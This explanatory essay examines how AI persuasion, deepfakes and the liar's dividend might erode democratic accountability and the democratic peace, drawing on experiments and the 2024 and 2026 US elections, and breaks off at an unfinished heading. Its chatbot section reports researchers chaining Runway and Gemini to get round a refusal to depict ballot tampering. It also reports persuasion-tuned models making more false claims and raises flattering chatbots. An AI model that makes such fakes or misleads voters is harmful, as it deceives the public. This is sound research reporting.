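# AI-driven democratic backsliding and the democratic peace

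## Why peace between democracies may depend on what voters know

The democratic peace is the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other, and the term also covers the theories that try to explain it. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that the spread of republican government might end Europe's constant wars, and political scientists have tested versions of his idea since the 1960s. Most of their explanations assume that voters can find out what their leaders do abroad.

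Artificial intelligence challenges that assumption. It lets a small team produce false news in bulk, tailor political messages to individuals (microtargeting), and make deepfakes, which are realistic video, audio or images of things that did not happen. If such material weakens democracies from within, the peace between them might weaken too.

### A claim about pairs of states

Democracies hardly ever fight each other, though they do fight other states. The United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Britain sent 45,000 troops. Most researchers therefore count conflict by the dyad, meaning a pair of states. They classify every country's government year by year, match each country with the others, and look at which pairs fought. Dean Babst used a simpler method in an early count in 1964. He went through a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and, according to Democracy Action Lab's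 *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a research brief from Stanford University, found none between two independent states with elected governments.

A few wars seem to contradict the claim, including the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States and the Spanish-American War. The political scientist John Owen argued that in such cases the two sides either did not see each other as liberal democracies or lacked genuinely liberal features.

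Democracies do not look especially peaceful when considered individually. Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais (2018) describe this as the standard result in *Triangulating War*, then offer a rival explanation that attributes peace between democracies to shared enemies rather than to democracy itself. Any explanation therefore has to account for why democracies show restraint mostly toward each other.

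### What might hold democracies back

One family of explanations holds that politicians in a democracy get used to bargaining, losing votes and trying again, and carry those norms of compromise into disputes with foreign governments that they believe share them. They don't expect compromise from an autocracy, so they follow rougher rules when dealing with one. This fits the pairwise pattern well. On this account, peace also depends on leaders and voters believing that the other country is a democracy, and they get much of that belief from the news.

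Another explanation, from Kant, is that citizens hesitate to start a war because they bear its burdens, while a ruler who bears none can start one lightly. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) reviews the modern versions. Elections let opponents remove a leader after a damaging or failed war, and a division of power gives more people the chance to veto a war. Campbell and colleagues also summarize an account in which two democracies in a dispute both mobilize slowly, which leaves diplomats time to find a settlement.

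The remaining explanations concern information. War is expensive, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it, because each government knows its own willingness to fight better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it. A bluff can therefore be hard to tell from a real threat.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down after making a public threat suffers audience costs, meaning political damage at home, and these grow as the public confrontation goes on. A bluffer has reason to avoid these growing costs, so staying in the contest is evidence of resolve. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is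 always less likely to back down. Surprisingly, visible military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies, and that this might ease the security dilemma between them, in which one state arms for its own safety and frightens the other into arming too.

*Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) added an opposition party to the model. The government and the opposition each declare in public whether they support using force, with voters' reactions in mind, and the foreign rival draws conclusions from both statements. A government with weak support for war cannot easily hide this, because the opposition gains by speaking up. If the opposition backs the threat, the rival has better reason to take it seriously. The rival learns something in either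 case, which lowers the probability of war in the model. The general idea, called transparency, is that other governments can infer a democracy's intentions from its public debate. A free press also helps foreigners learn about a state's forces, its preferences and the extent of dissent.

Some of these explanations conflict. A foreign government should doubt a democracy's threats if voters punish leaders for going to war, but believe them if voters punish leaders for bluffing. Schultz's 1999 study compared these two views against the record of past disputes, which favored the second. Schultz also concedes that the theory has a gap, because bluffing can be a good strategy and it is unclear why sensible voters would punish a leader for it. Fearon assumed that voters care about national honor, while in a later model they treat the broken commitment as a sign of incompetence. Neither explanation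 is complete, and critics doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises.

### How elected leaders weaken a democracy

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press and other checks on power. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, limits the term to cases where those who run the state weaken or abolish institutions that a working democracy depends on. By then, classic coups and crude ballot fraud had become rarer, while slower methods had spread.

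Bermeo describes executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader removes checks on the office one by one, through legal channels. Her fullest example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2004 revision of the penal code let the state prosecute journalists for discussing any subject the authorities deemed controversial. Constitutional changes in 2010 let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges, and after a 2014 law more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months. Voters or their representatives had approved all of these changes. Bermeo also describes strategic manipulation, in which incumbents tilt an election long before polling day, for instance by hampering their opponents' access to the media or keeping candidates off the ballot.

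Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018), in *How Democracies Die*, give a similar account of elected leaders but put more weight on two unwritten rules. Mutual toleration means that competing parties accept one another as legitimate rivals. Forbearance means that politicians refrain from using their legal powers to the full. They argue that extreme partisan polarization has weakened both norms in the United States. They also stress that people may notice little of a democracy's erosion while living through it. In a 2011 survey, years after Hugo Chávez's government had packed Venezuela's supreme court, 51% of Venezuelans still rated their country's democracy at 8 or higher out of 10.

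Set against the explanations of the democratic peace, each kind of erosion threatens something different.

| What erodes | What it would damage | How |
|---|---|---|
| Independent press | Audience costs, transparency | Voters do not hear of a retreat, and foreign governments lose a source they trusted |
| Opposition parties, fair elections | Audience costs, transparency, constraints | Nobody credible contradicts the government, and voters cannot easily remove it |
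| Courts and legislatures | Constraints | Fewer people can delay or veto a war |
| Mutual toleration, forbearance | Norms of compromise | Leaders who treat opponents at home as enemies have less of a habit to carry abroad |

The last row is the most speculative, since a politician could be ruthless at home and accommodating in diplomacy. But the loss of mutual toleration would probably also make the opposition's signal less informative. A foreign rival learns nothing from the opposition denouncing a government threat if the opposition denounces everything the government does.

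### From AI to backsliding, and from backsliding to conflict

The argument that AI could make war between states more likely by weakening democracy depends on two claims: that AI weakens democracy, and that weaker democracy makes such conflict more likely. Bermeo's definition makes the first claim harder to establish, because it treats backsliding as something that people in power do. Under that definition, a flood of fake videos from anonymous accounts is not itself backsliding, but it contributes if officeholders exploit the confusion to win, discredit the press or disable a court.

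The second link depends largely on the press. In *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, Potter and Baum (2010) argue that audience costs require a free press. Leaders have good reason to hide a failed bluff, and opponents who want to expose it need a way to reach the public. Democratic leaders must therefore constrain themselves twice, first by letting independent media develop and then by making the threat in public. A leader who controls the media has more freedom at home but can no longer persuade foreigners that retreat is impossible.

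Potter and Baum do not think this works smoothly even in healthy democracies. Reporters depend on officials for much of their foreign news, and most voters pay it little attention. The later *Looking for Democratic Constraint* (Baum and Potter 2015) says that constraint requires both an opposition strong enough to alert the public and media that reach enough people to spread the warning. Even then, the public may not get its way. Four days before the invasion of Iraq, 54% of Britons thought a war unjustified and 30% thought it justified, but Tony Blair went ahead.

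Audience costs apply to individual states, so they don't fully explain a peace between pairs of states. Potter and Baum report an idea about pairs from the political scientist Douglas Van Belle. When two democracies quarrel, each public treats the other country's independent press as a legitimate source, so neither leader can monopolize the story. A leader can do so in a quarrel with an autocracy, because voters dismiss the autocracy's news as propaganda. If voters came to suspect all foreign footage of being fake, leaders would start to be able to monopolize the story in quarrels between democracies too.

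In *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, Morse and Pratt (2025) apply this literature to today's "information disorder", a media environment in which almost anyone can publish, falsehoods spread fast, algorithms favor the sensational, and citizens lack a shared set of facts. They think AI may make it worse. They expect democracies to suffer more than autocracies, because a democracy works only if voters learn what their leader did and reward or punish the leader for it. Russia and China already filter what their citizens see, and the Chinese government has directed AI developers to build systems that keep to its line on Taiwan. Open societies are also easier to target from abroad. If voters can no longer hold leaders to account, democracies should lose some of their advantage in crisis bargaining.

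That last step is a conditional prediction, and Morse and Pratt call for research to test it. They acknowledge that scholars still dispute how much misinformation changes political opinions, and that new media may strengthen accountability in countries where the state used to censor older media.

Their argument also implies that the democratic peace could weaken without backsliding in Bermeo's sense. Voters could become less able to tell what is true while elections, courts and newspapers all stay formally intact. Audience costs would then fall, and a researcher who measured only institutions might miss the change.

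*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives a reason to think some leaders would polarize the public rather than try to prevent polarization. In this mathematical model, a governing elite needs a majority to enact a policy, can pay to shift public opinion, and does not know which policy it will want next. An evenly divided public makes it cheaper to change course later. Reversing a policy that 80% of voters support means moving about 30% of the electorate, compared with about 2% if 52% support it. Kunievsky proves that whenever a single elite intervenes, it moves opinion toward an even split. AI makes persuasion cheaper, which speeds up this process.

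When two opposed elites alternate in power, the result can reverse. The rival can also easily win over a divided public, so the current government may prefer to push opinion so far to one side that the rival would not find it worth the cost to bring it back. The required distance from an even split is Δ, where the cost of moving opinion that far, c(Δ), equals H, the value of getting one's policy. Δ grows as persuasion costs fall. Once Δ exceeds half the electorate, the government cannot push opinion far enough to deter the rival, and in the long-run simulations low costs lead both elites to move opinion back toward an even split.

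The model assumes that persuasion works and describes how elites would use it. Its polarization is also milder than the kind that worries Levitsky and Ziblatt, since a country can split 50–50 over a tariff without the two sides becoming hostile. The model therefore provides little more than a motive for the first link.

### An illustration with numbers

Voters' knowledge can affect whether a leader goes to war, as in this example with hypothetical numbers. A leader has publicly threatened a neighboring state, and the neighbor has refused to give way. Fighting would do the leader 6 units of harm. Backing down would do 10 × *p* units, where *p* is the chance that voters learn of the retreat and accept it as fact. The leader fights if backing down would do more harm than fighting, which is the case when *p* is above 0.6.

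With an effective press, say *p* = 0.8, the leader loses 8 by retreating. The leader would rather fight, and a neighbor that knows this will find the threat credible. If the press weakens, or the leader can dismiss true reports of the retreat as fabrications (an advantage called the liar's dividend), *p* might fall to 0.4. The leader would then lose only 4 by retreating and would choose to retreat, so the threat would no longer be credible.

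Empty threats become dangerous when the neighbor cannot tell what kind of leader it faces. Suppose some leaders would lose only 3 by fighting, while others would lose 6. At *p* = 0.8, both kinds would carry out a threat. At *p* = 0.4, the leader who would lose 3 still fights, because 3 is less than 4, but the leader who would lose 6 backs down. Their threats sound identical, so a neighbor that has seen a few bluffs may resist a real one.

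But a low *p* also makes it easier to leave a crisis. Suppose the neighbor has angry voters of its own and will not give way. At *p* = 0.8, the original leader loses 8 by retreating and 6 by fighting, and so fights. At *p* = 0.4, the same leader loses only 4 by retreating, and there is no war. High audience costs make threats believable but crises hard to escape, so two democracies that both have them could trap each other. A less informed public should therefore mean more bluffing and more defiance of threats. Whether it also means more wars depends on whether misread threats cause more wars than easier retreats prevent, which the theory alone does not settle.

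### Diplomats, spies and better information

Governments can use their embassies and intelligence services to check a viral video before acting on it, but this gives leaders only limited protection from false information. Potter and Baum cite evidence that elites often lack independent information about emerging events and rely on the media like everyone else. Morse and Pratt point out that leaders sometimes cling to beliefs that their own agencies reject. They give the example of Donald Trump, who publicly doubted the finding that Russia interfered in the 2016 election.

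Still, the objection seriously weakens the scenario in which a deepfake tricks a president into war. It weakens the argument about audience costs much less, because those costs depend on voters. Good intelligence could even make that problem worse, since an embassy that correctly estimates *p* at 0.4 would tell its government that the threat is not credible.

AI might also leave people better informed. Sticher (2024), in *War and peace in the age of AI*, argues that despite the attention to disinformation, decision-makers will have better information about what their adversaries intend and do. States would then have other ways to tell a bluff from a real threat. Morse and Pratt suggest that because chatbots tend to summarize the conventional wisdom, they might also protect citizens against misinformation, although a chatbot that flatters its users could just as well entrench what they already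 believe. In the illustration, an accurate chatbot that voters trust raises *p*.

This is a serious possibility, and if it came true for voters, the first link would weaken considerably. The case of leaders is more complicated, because Sticher's claim is a forecast and knowing what a leader intends today is different from knowing what that leader will do once backing down carries little political penalty. Audience costs change a leader's incentives, which surveillance does not do, however good it is. Autocracies would also get better intelligence, so war might become rarer everywhere while relations between democracies became less distinctive.

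## Experiments on AI persuasion, deepfakes and accountability

AI could weaken audience costs by persuading voters of something false or making them doubt something true. Researchers have tested both possibilities in survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to see different material and then compare their answers. In other survey experiments that don't involve AI, researchers have tested whether voters punish a leader for breaking a promise abroad and whether foreigners still trust a bitterly divided country.

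### Chatbots as persuaders

In the 2025 article *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted about it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told each model which side to argue. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the strongest models of the time moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved it by 6.1 points, about 3 fewer than chatting with the same model.

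Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. They moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than simply telling models to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Extra training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a second model scores at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sends the one it predicts will persuade most. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, and it made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. A government or party could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's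 cooperation.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a byproduct, because a model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

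However, listeners don't seem to notice the falsehoods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up.

That project compared newer models with human experts across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. AI was also better at getting people to act. On average, people gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity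 after talking to AI than after talking to a canvasser.

People's opinions of well-known candidates move less. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes the result as a shift of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, larger than the average effect of political advertising. The chatbots were most persuasive with people who initially opposed the candidate, and when they discussed policy rather than personality. The models were told to stay factual, and most of their claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims.

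In a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. A plausible reason is that voters had heard much less about psychedelics than about Trump. If so, foreign policy is a concern because most voters don't follow it closely. A chatbot explaining an obscure dispute with another democracy would be talking to people who, like the Massachusetts voters, had heard little about the subject.

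### Does microtargeting add anything?

Personalization adds a little to AI's persuasive effect. Hackenburg and Tappin's team tried several ways of giving models information about the person they were talking to, including demographics, party and reasons for holding a view. Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no single method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored and generic messages on controversial issues in the United States and found that the tailored ones were not clearly more persuasive.

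Some results are more favorable to targeting. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when they matched their ideology. They were also willing to give about $2 more in every $100 to politicians who used such messages, for a typical difference in ideology. But people's ratings of a message are weaker evidence of persuasion than a change in their opinions. *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes* (2021) tested targeting with a fake video meant to discredit a politician, and targeting strengthened the video's effect only in a small subgroup.

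A good general message therefore persuades nearly as well as a tailored one. A campaign might still tailor its messages, because AI makes tailoring cheap and half a point can decide a close race. It might also use tailoring to promise different things to different groups. That would damage accountability even if neither promise were more persuasive than a general one, and these experiments would not detect the damage because they measure only persuasion.

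### Deepfakes: belief and damage

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made their own deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners. They found that the videos were about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. According to *Deepfakes Fool Voters*, PoliSciData's summary of the paper, up to half of the 5,750 Americans in the sample judged the deepfakes credible. Exposure also lowered opinions of the politician shown, by about as much as other fake news did, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

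A more recent experiment suggests that a deepfake can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers realize it is fake (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*). The experiment took place in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021, with more than 3,000 adults. According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), American participants saw either a genuine political address or a fake in which Nancy Pelosi sympathized with the Capitol rioters, while Dutch participants saw either a genuine address or a fake in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacked immigration.

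Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine videos, yet they thought less of the politicians afterward. The drop was largest among the politicians' supporters. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Americans did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, found much the same with 802 Austrians. In their deepfake, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Christian refugees from Ukraine were particularly welcome. Viewers rated it the least credible of four videos, but they rated her integrity at 3.54 on a seven-point scale, against 4.06 among those who saw the authentic clip, a small effect (a standardized difference of 0.30). A cruder fake, spliced together from real audio, spread the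 false belief that she favored Christian refugees at least as effectively, but did not significantly lower ratings of her integrity.

These findings are compatible with Barari and colleagues' results because the comparisons differ. Barari and colleagues compared a false video with the same falsehood in other formats, while the European teams compared a false video with a true one. A deepfake can hurt a politician without doing more harm than a false headline. For accountability, the low cost of producing AI video may therefore matter more than its realism.

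The viewers who recognized the 2021 videos as fake also had visible glitches and wildly uncharacteristic speeches to go on. Newer fakes are harder to detect. For *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a June 2026 report, Amacher, Banner and colleagues showed 632 Americans a real or AI-generated video about a fictional housing measure. Only 16.4% of those who saw a synthetic video identified it as synthetic, even after the researchers told them that it might be, and 58.7% thought it was real. The synthetic videos changed opinions about as much as the real ones. But both versions argued for or against the same measure, so the experiment shows that an artificial speaker can replace a human one, but provides little evidence about how much an invented scandal would change opinions.

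### Calling a real video fake

In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report from several studies that politicians can gain support by calling a real scandal fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. The gain extends beyond their own supporters but is less reliable when the evidence is a video.

In the same team's 2025 paper, participants saw text or video of a former politician making an embarrassing remark, followed by the politician's response or no response. Grohmann, Halle and Appel summarize the results in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. When the remark appeared in text, claiming it was disinformation won more support than silence or an apology. When it appeared in video, pointing to the general spread of disinformation did no better than silence. Blaming political opponents for the story showed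 some signs of working.

Grohmann and colleagues suspected it was too early to dismiss the liar's dividend for video. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologized or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, a large difference.

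It's less clear that the lie produced the 1.2-point difference, since only about 0.2 points came from a stronger belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest could reflect the damage an apology does by confirming the story. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, while Schiff and colleagues had no apology group in their video tests. The two results can therefore both be right, with denial working better than admitting to the video but perhaps no better than saying nothing.

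Outsiders can also discredit true footage. In an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart (2023), with 788 people in its second wave, an accusation of misinformation or disinformation made an authentic video less credible but did not change policy preferences. Participants found the accusation of disinformation less believable than the milder accusation of misinformation. Partisanship may make such accusations more effective. In Barari and colleagues' experiments, it strongly predicted how well people recognized real videos, but not how well they spotted deepfakes.

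The split between text and video matters for audience costs. A leader usually makes a public threat in front of many cameras, so it would be difficult to deny. Evidence of the retreat is more often text, such as a leaked memo or a reporter's account of a concession. If the liar's dividend is strongest against text, a leader could deny the retreat more easily than the threat.

### How long the effects last

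Most of these effects shrink quickly, although chatbot conversations have left traces for months.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with GPT-4o on UK issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | About 9 points | 36–42% of it left after one month |
| Chats about US candidates (Lin and colleagues, in Vargiu and Nai) | 2–3 points | About a third left after one month |
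| Chats with newer models on UK issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma (Petrova) | Lower opinion of the politician | Largely gone within the week |
| False accusation against a real video (Hameleers and Marquart) | Lower credibility | Still present after three days |

Human persuaders did worse than AI in the 2026 follow-up, with their effect falling from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The extra charitable giving had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later. Weikmann et al. and Grohmann et al. measured opinions only once, so it is unknown how long the effects they found last.

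The rapid fading of a false belief is less reassuring in a crisis than in an election campaign. A confrontation between two governments can begin and end within days, so a false belief that lasts a week could outlast it.

### Accountability in foreign policy

The standard experiment on audience costs is Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Tomz asked American adults to read about a country that invaded its neighbor. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then did not. The outcome was the same in both, but more people disapproved of the president who had made the empty threat. This supports the assumption in Fearon's model that voters punish a bluff, at least in a hypothetical case.

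Tomz's respondents read about the threat and the retreat as plain facts, so the experiment measures how much voters punish a bluff they know about, but not how often they would find out about one. The liar's dividend experiments address that second question, but for drunkenness and embarrassing remarks rather than broken threats. Researchers could easily combine the two designs by showing voters a report that their leader has backed down, having the leader call it a fabrication, and measuring approval. They could then ask a second sample, in the rival country, whether they would believe the leader's next threat.

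Disinformation might also damage relations between states by polarizing the public in one of them. Cantrell's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Of Ripple Effects and Reverberations*, treats foreign policy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and with people at home at the same time. A foreign state could use disinformation to polarize a rival's public, which would make the rival a less reliable partner. Its next government may abandon its agreements, and its voters are less likely to hold the current one to its word. Other states may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides if they don't trust the country to keep it, which is known as a commitment problem.

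Cantrell tested the two halves of this chain separately. In the first experiment, participants saw false political stories that were new to them, with no detectable effect on affective polarization, meaning hostility toward the other party. Cantrell suggests that participants may already have rated the other party so low that their ratings had little room to fall (a floor effect). There were signs of other social and political effects even among participants who disbelieved the stories, a pattern similar to the deepfake results.

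The second experiment built on Myrick (2022), who had found that polarization in the United States lowers British confidence in it as an ally. Cantrell asked whether that loss of confidence makes the public less willing to cooperate. Respondents considered an offer from a country called Aurl, knowing that another country, Zerm, might invade if they refused. Polarization in Aurl modestly raised the perceived risk that it would break its word, but not necessarily enough to change whether people wanted to cooperate.

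The evidence here does not establish that disinformation increases polarization, though polarization does modestly increase distrust. It is even less certain that this distrust changes policy, because governments, not survey respondents, decide whether to sign agreements. Cantrell's results also concern cooperation, and public hesitation about an agreement is far from support for a war.

### Outside the survey

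Survey experiments hold people's attention better than politics usually does. In the 2026 experiments, the typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign got 5% of voters to sit through one, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.65 points at first (5% of 12.9) and, if the effect faded at the same rate, by about 0.1 points some months later. Reaching more voters would matter much more than small improvements in persuasiveness.

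It is uncertain whether people would choose such conversations. Hackenburg and Tappin's participants could collect their fixed fee after two exchanges but went on for seven on average, which suggests some interest. However, they had signed up for a paid survey. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and hidden persuasion might work better or worse.

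Voters outside an experiment also hear replies. A rival campaign can run its own chatbot, reporters can check a video, and the politician's friends may or may not vouch for it. Much of the persuasion might cancel out if both sides use equally good systems, but it won't if one party controls the main platforms. In that case, a single-message experiment would be closer to real conditions, so the effects may be largest where backsliding has already begun.

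Effects over years are the hardest to study. The longest follow-up in these experiments ran for ten months after conversations on a handful of policy issues, but the damage that worries theorists of the democratic peace would build up over many elections. Repetition may also matter, since American viewers who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought even less of her, though they found it no more believable.

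Another limitation of random assignment is that it reveals only differences between groups, and everyone, including the control group, knows that deepfakes exist. If that knowledge has made people more suspicious of all footage, both groups will be equally suspicious and the experiment will show no effect. Grohmann and colleagues' data hint at this. People who watched one of the two politicians and then read that politician's apology still placed the genuine video, on average, at the "undecided" midpoint of the scale from authentic to manipulated. The question included a definition of deepfakes, which may have prompted some of the doubt, but no one had told them that the video was fake.

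## AI in recent elections and international crises

Campaigns have now used enough AI to give some idea of what it does outside a survey.

### The 2024 election

Neither large-scale AI disinformation nor attacks on election infrastructure occurred in the 2024 American election, according to *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections*, an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Many observers had predicted that AI would badly disrupt the election, and these were among the worst scenarios.

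In January 2024, New Hampshire Democrats received robocalls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, which Biden won anyway. A Russian operation called Doppelganger promoted some of its websites with AI-made advertisements. But that October, the Atlantic Council (2024) observed that people treated most deepfakes as memes rather than as credible evidence.

People who wanted to mislead voters mostly used older methods, such as text posts and video taken out of context. Paul Barrett of New York University told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that generative AI had turned out to be unnecessary. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the liar's dividend experiments, saw no massive last-minute campaign that misled people about polling places and affected turnout.

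Felix Simon and Sacha Altay made the general skeptical case in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue that falsehoods were never scarce and that the minority of people who see a lot of them tend to seek them out, so a larger supply adds little. More realistic fakes also add little, because a crude one already satisfies someone who wants to believe it. They add that votes depend on party loyalty, the economy and many other things that a video does not change.

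Campaigns used almost no AI in their advertising in 2024. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that researchers at Wesleyan University identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in that cycle. A small effect from so few ads is therefore little reassurance about what more of them would do, and there were far more in 2026.

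### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer and looking for signs of AI in the ads it already tracks. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) calls the result an undercount, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and many uses of AI leave no visible trace.

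| Date of count | AI-made ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million |
| After the vote | Not stated | $187 million |

The last figure comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the journalism institute Poynter. Campaigns spend heavily near the end of a race, which partly explains the rise during the year but not the jump since 2024.

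Greenwood (2026) reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* that political advertisers spent more than $12 billion, so AI-made ads accounted for only roughly 1.5% of the total. The Wesleyan figures include the full estimated spending on an ad even if AI supplied only part of it, so they are a better guide to how widely the ads ran than to how much AI contributed.

Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democrats for 12%, with independents and issue groups making up the rest. In September, Republicans accounted for 83% of the spending and Democrats for 14%. The gap is consistent with a survey of political consultants, in which more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day. PolitiFact noted that Democrats also used AI, including in the Texas primaries. Only 27% of the ads in the October count carried an AI disclaimer.

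In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton released a realistic ad in which an AI-made version of the Democrat, James Talarico, delivered remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity. *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026) reports that Talarico had made such remarks, but that the ad changed some of the wording and removed some context. A separate group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six ads with AI-made content mocking Talarico. In one, he appeared to call Jesus a radical feminist.

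Talarico's victory is consistent with the conclusion of Javaid (2026), who reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not swayed voters. But Democrats beat their polls nationally and took both chambers of Congress, so he might have won by more without the deepfakes. The midterms make it hard to believe that AI-made ads could overcome a strong national swing. A shift of a point or two would not be visible in the results, and the experiments give little reason to expect a larger effect for a well-known candidate.

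The ads may also have annoyed people. In a survey by the political consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on Talarico's own words.

### What chatbots told voters

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting, drawing on the social media feeds of real election deniers. Ahmed (2026), a member of the team, recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure. They did make small mistakes. Claude rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials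 count ballots only when party observers are present.

The results for images were much worse. Every tool the team tried produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the team showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated. They failed again when retested after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools.

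Some of the safeguards were easy to get around. When the team asked Runway, an image and video generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it showed ordinary mail instead. Gemini then replaced the mail with ballots on request. By October, Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and now answered such requests with cartoons.

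A chatbot could therefore give a voter good help with a written rumor and bad help with a suspicious photograph. But only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the election, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). The paper also reports tests in which chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If everyone in that 8% had asked one such question, about one in 200 American adults would have received a wrong answer. Morse and Pratt suggest that chatbots may eventually make voters better informed, but in 2026 chatbots reached too few people to do much good or harm.

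### After the polls closed

Rumors of fraud spread anyway. *After the Vote*, by the social media monitoring company Open Measures, describes thousands of accounts that treated power outages and machine errors as a plot against Republican voters. The rumors faded after President Donald Trump told *The New York Times* he was willing to accept the results. He later shared posts suggesting the election was dishonest, but they gained little wider attention and led to no offline protests.

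The timing suggests that one officeholder's statement mattered more than the number of posts. This fits Bermeo's account, in which people in power carry out the backsliding. Some of the pressure on election administration in 2026 was unrelated to AI. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the federal government had ended much of its security training and information sharing for election officials, and that the administration was itself repeating falsehoods about elections. State and local governments continued to run the elections.

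### Who makes the content

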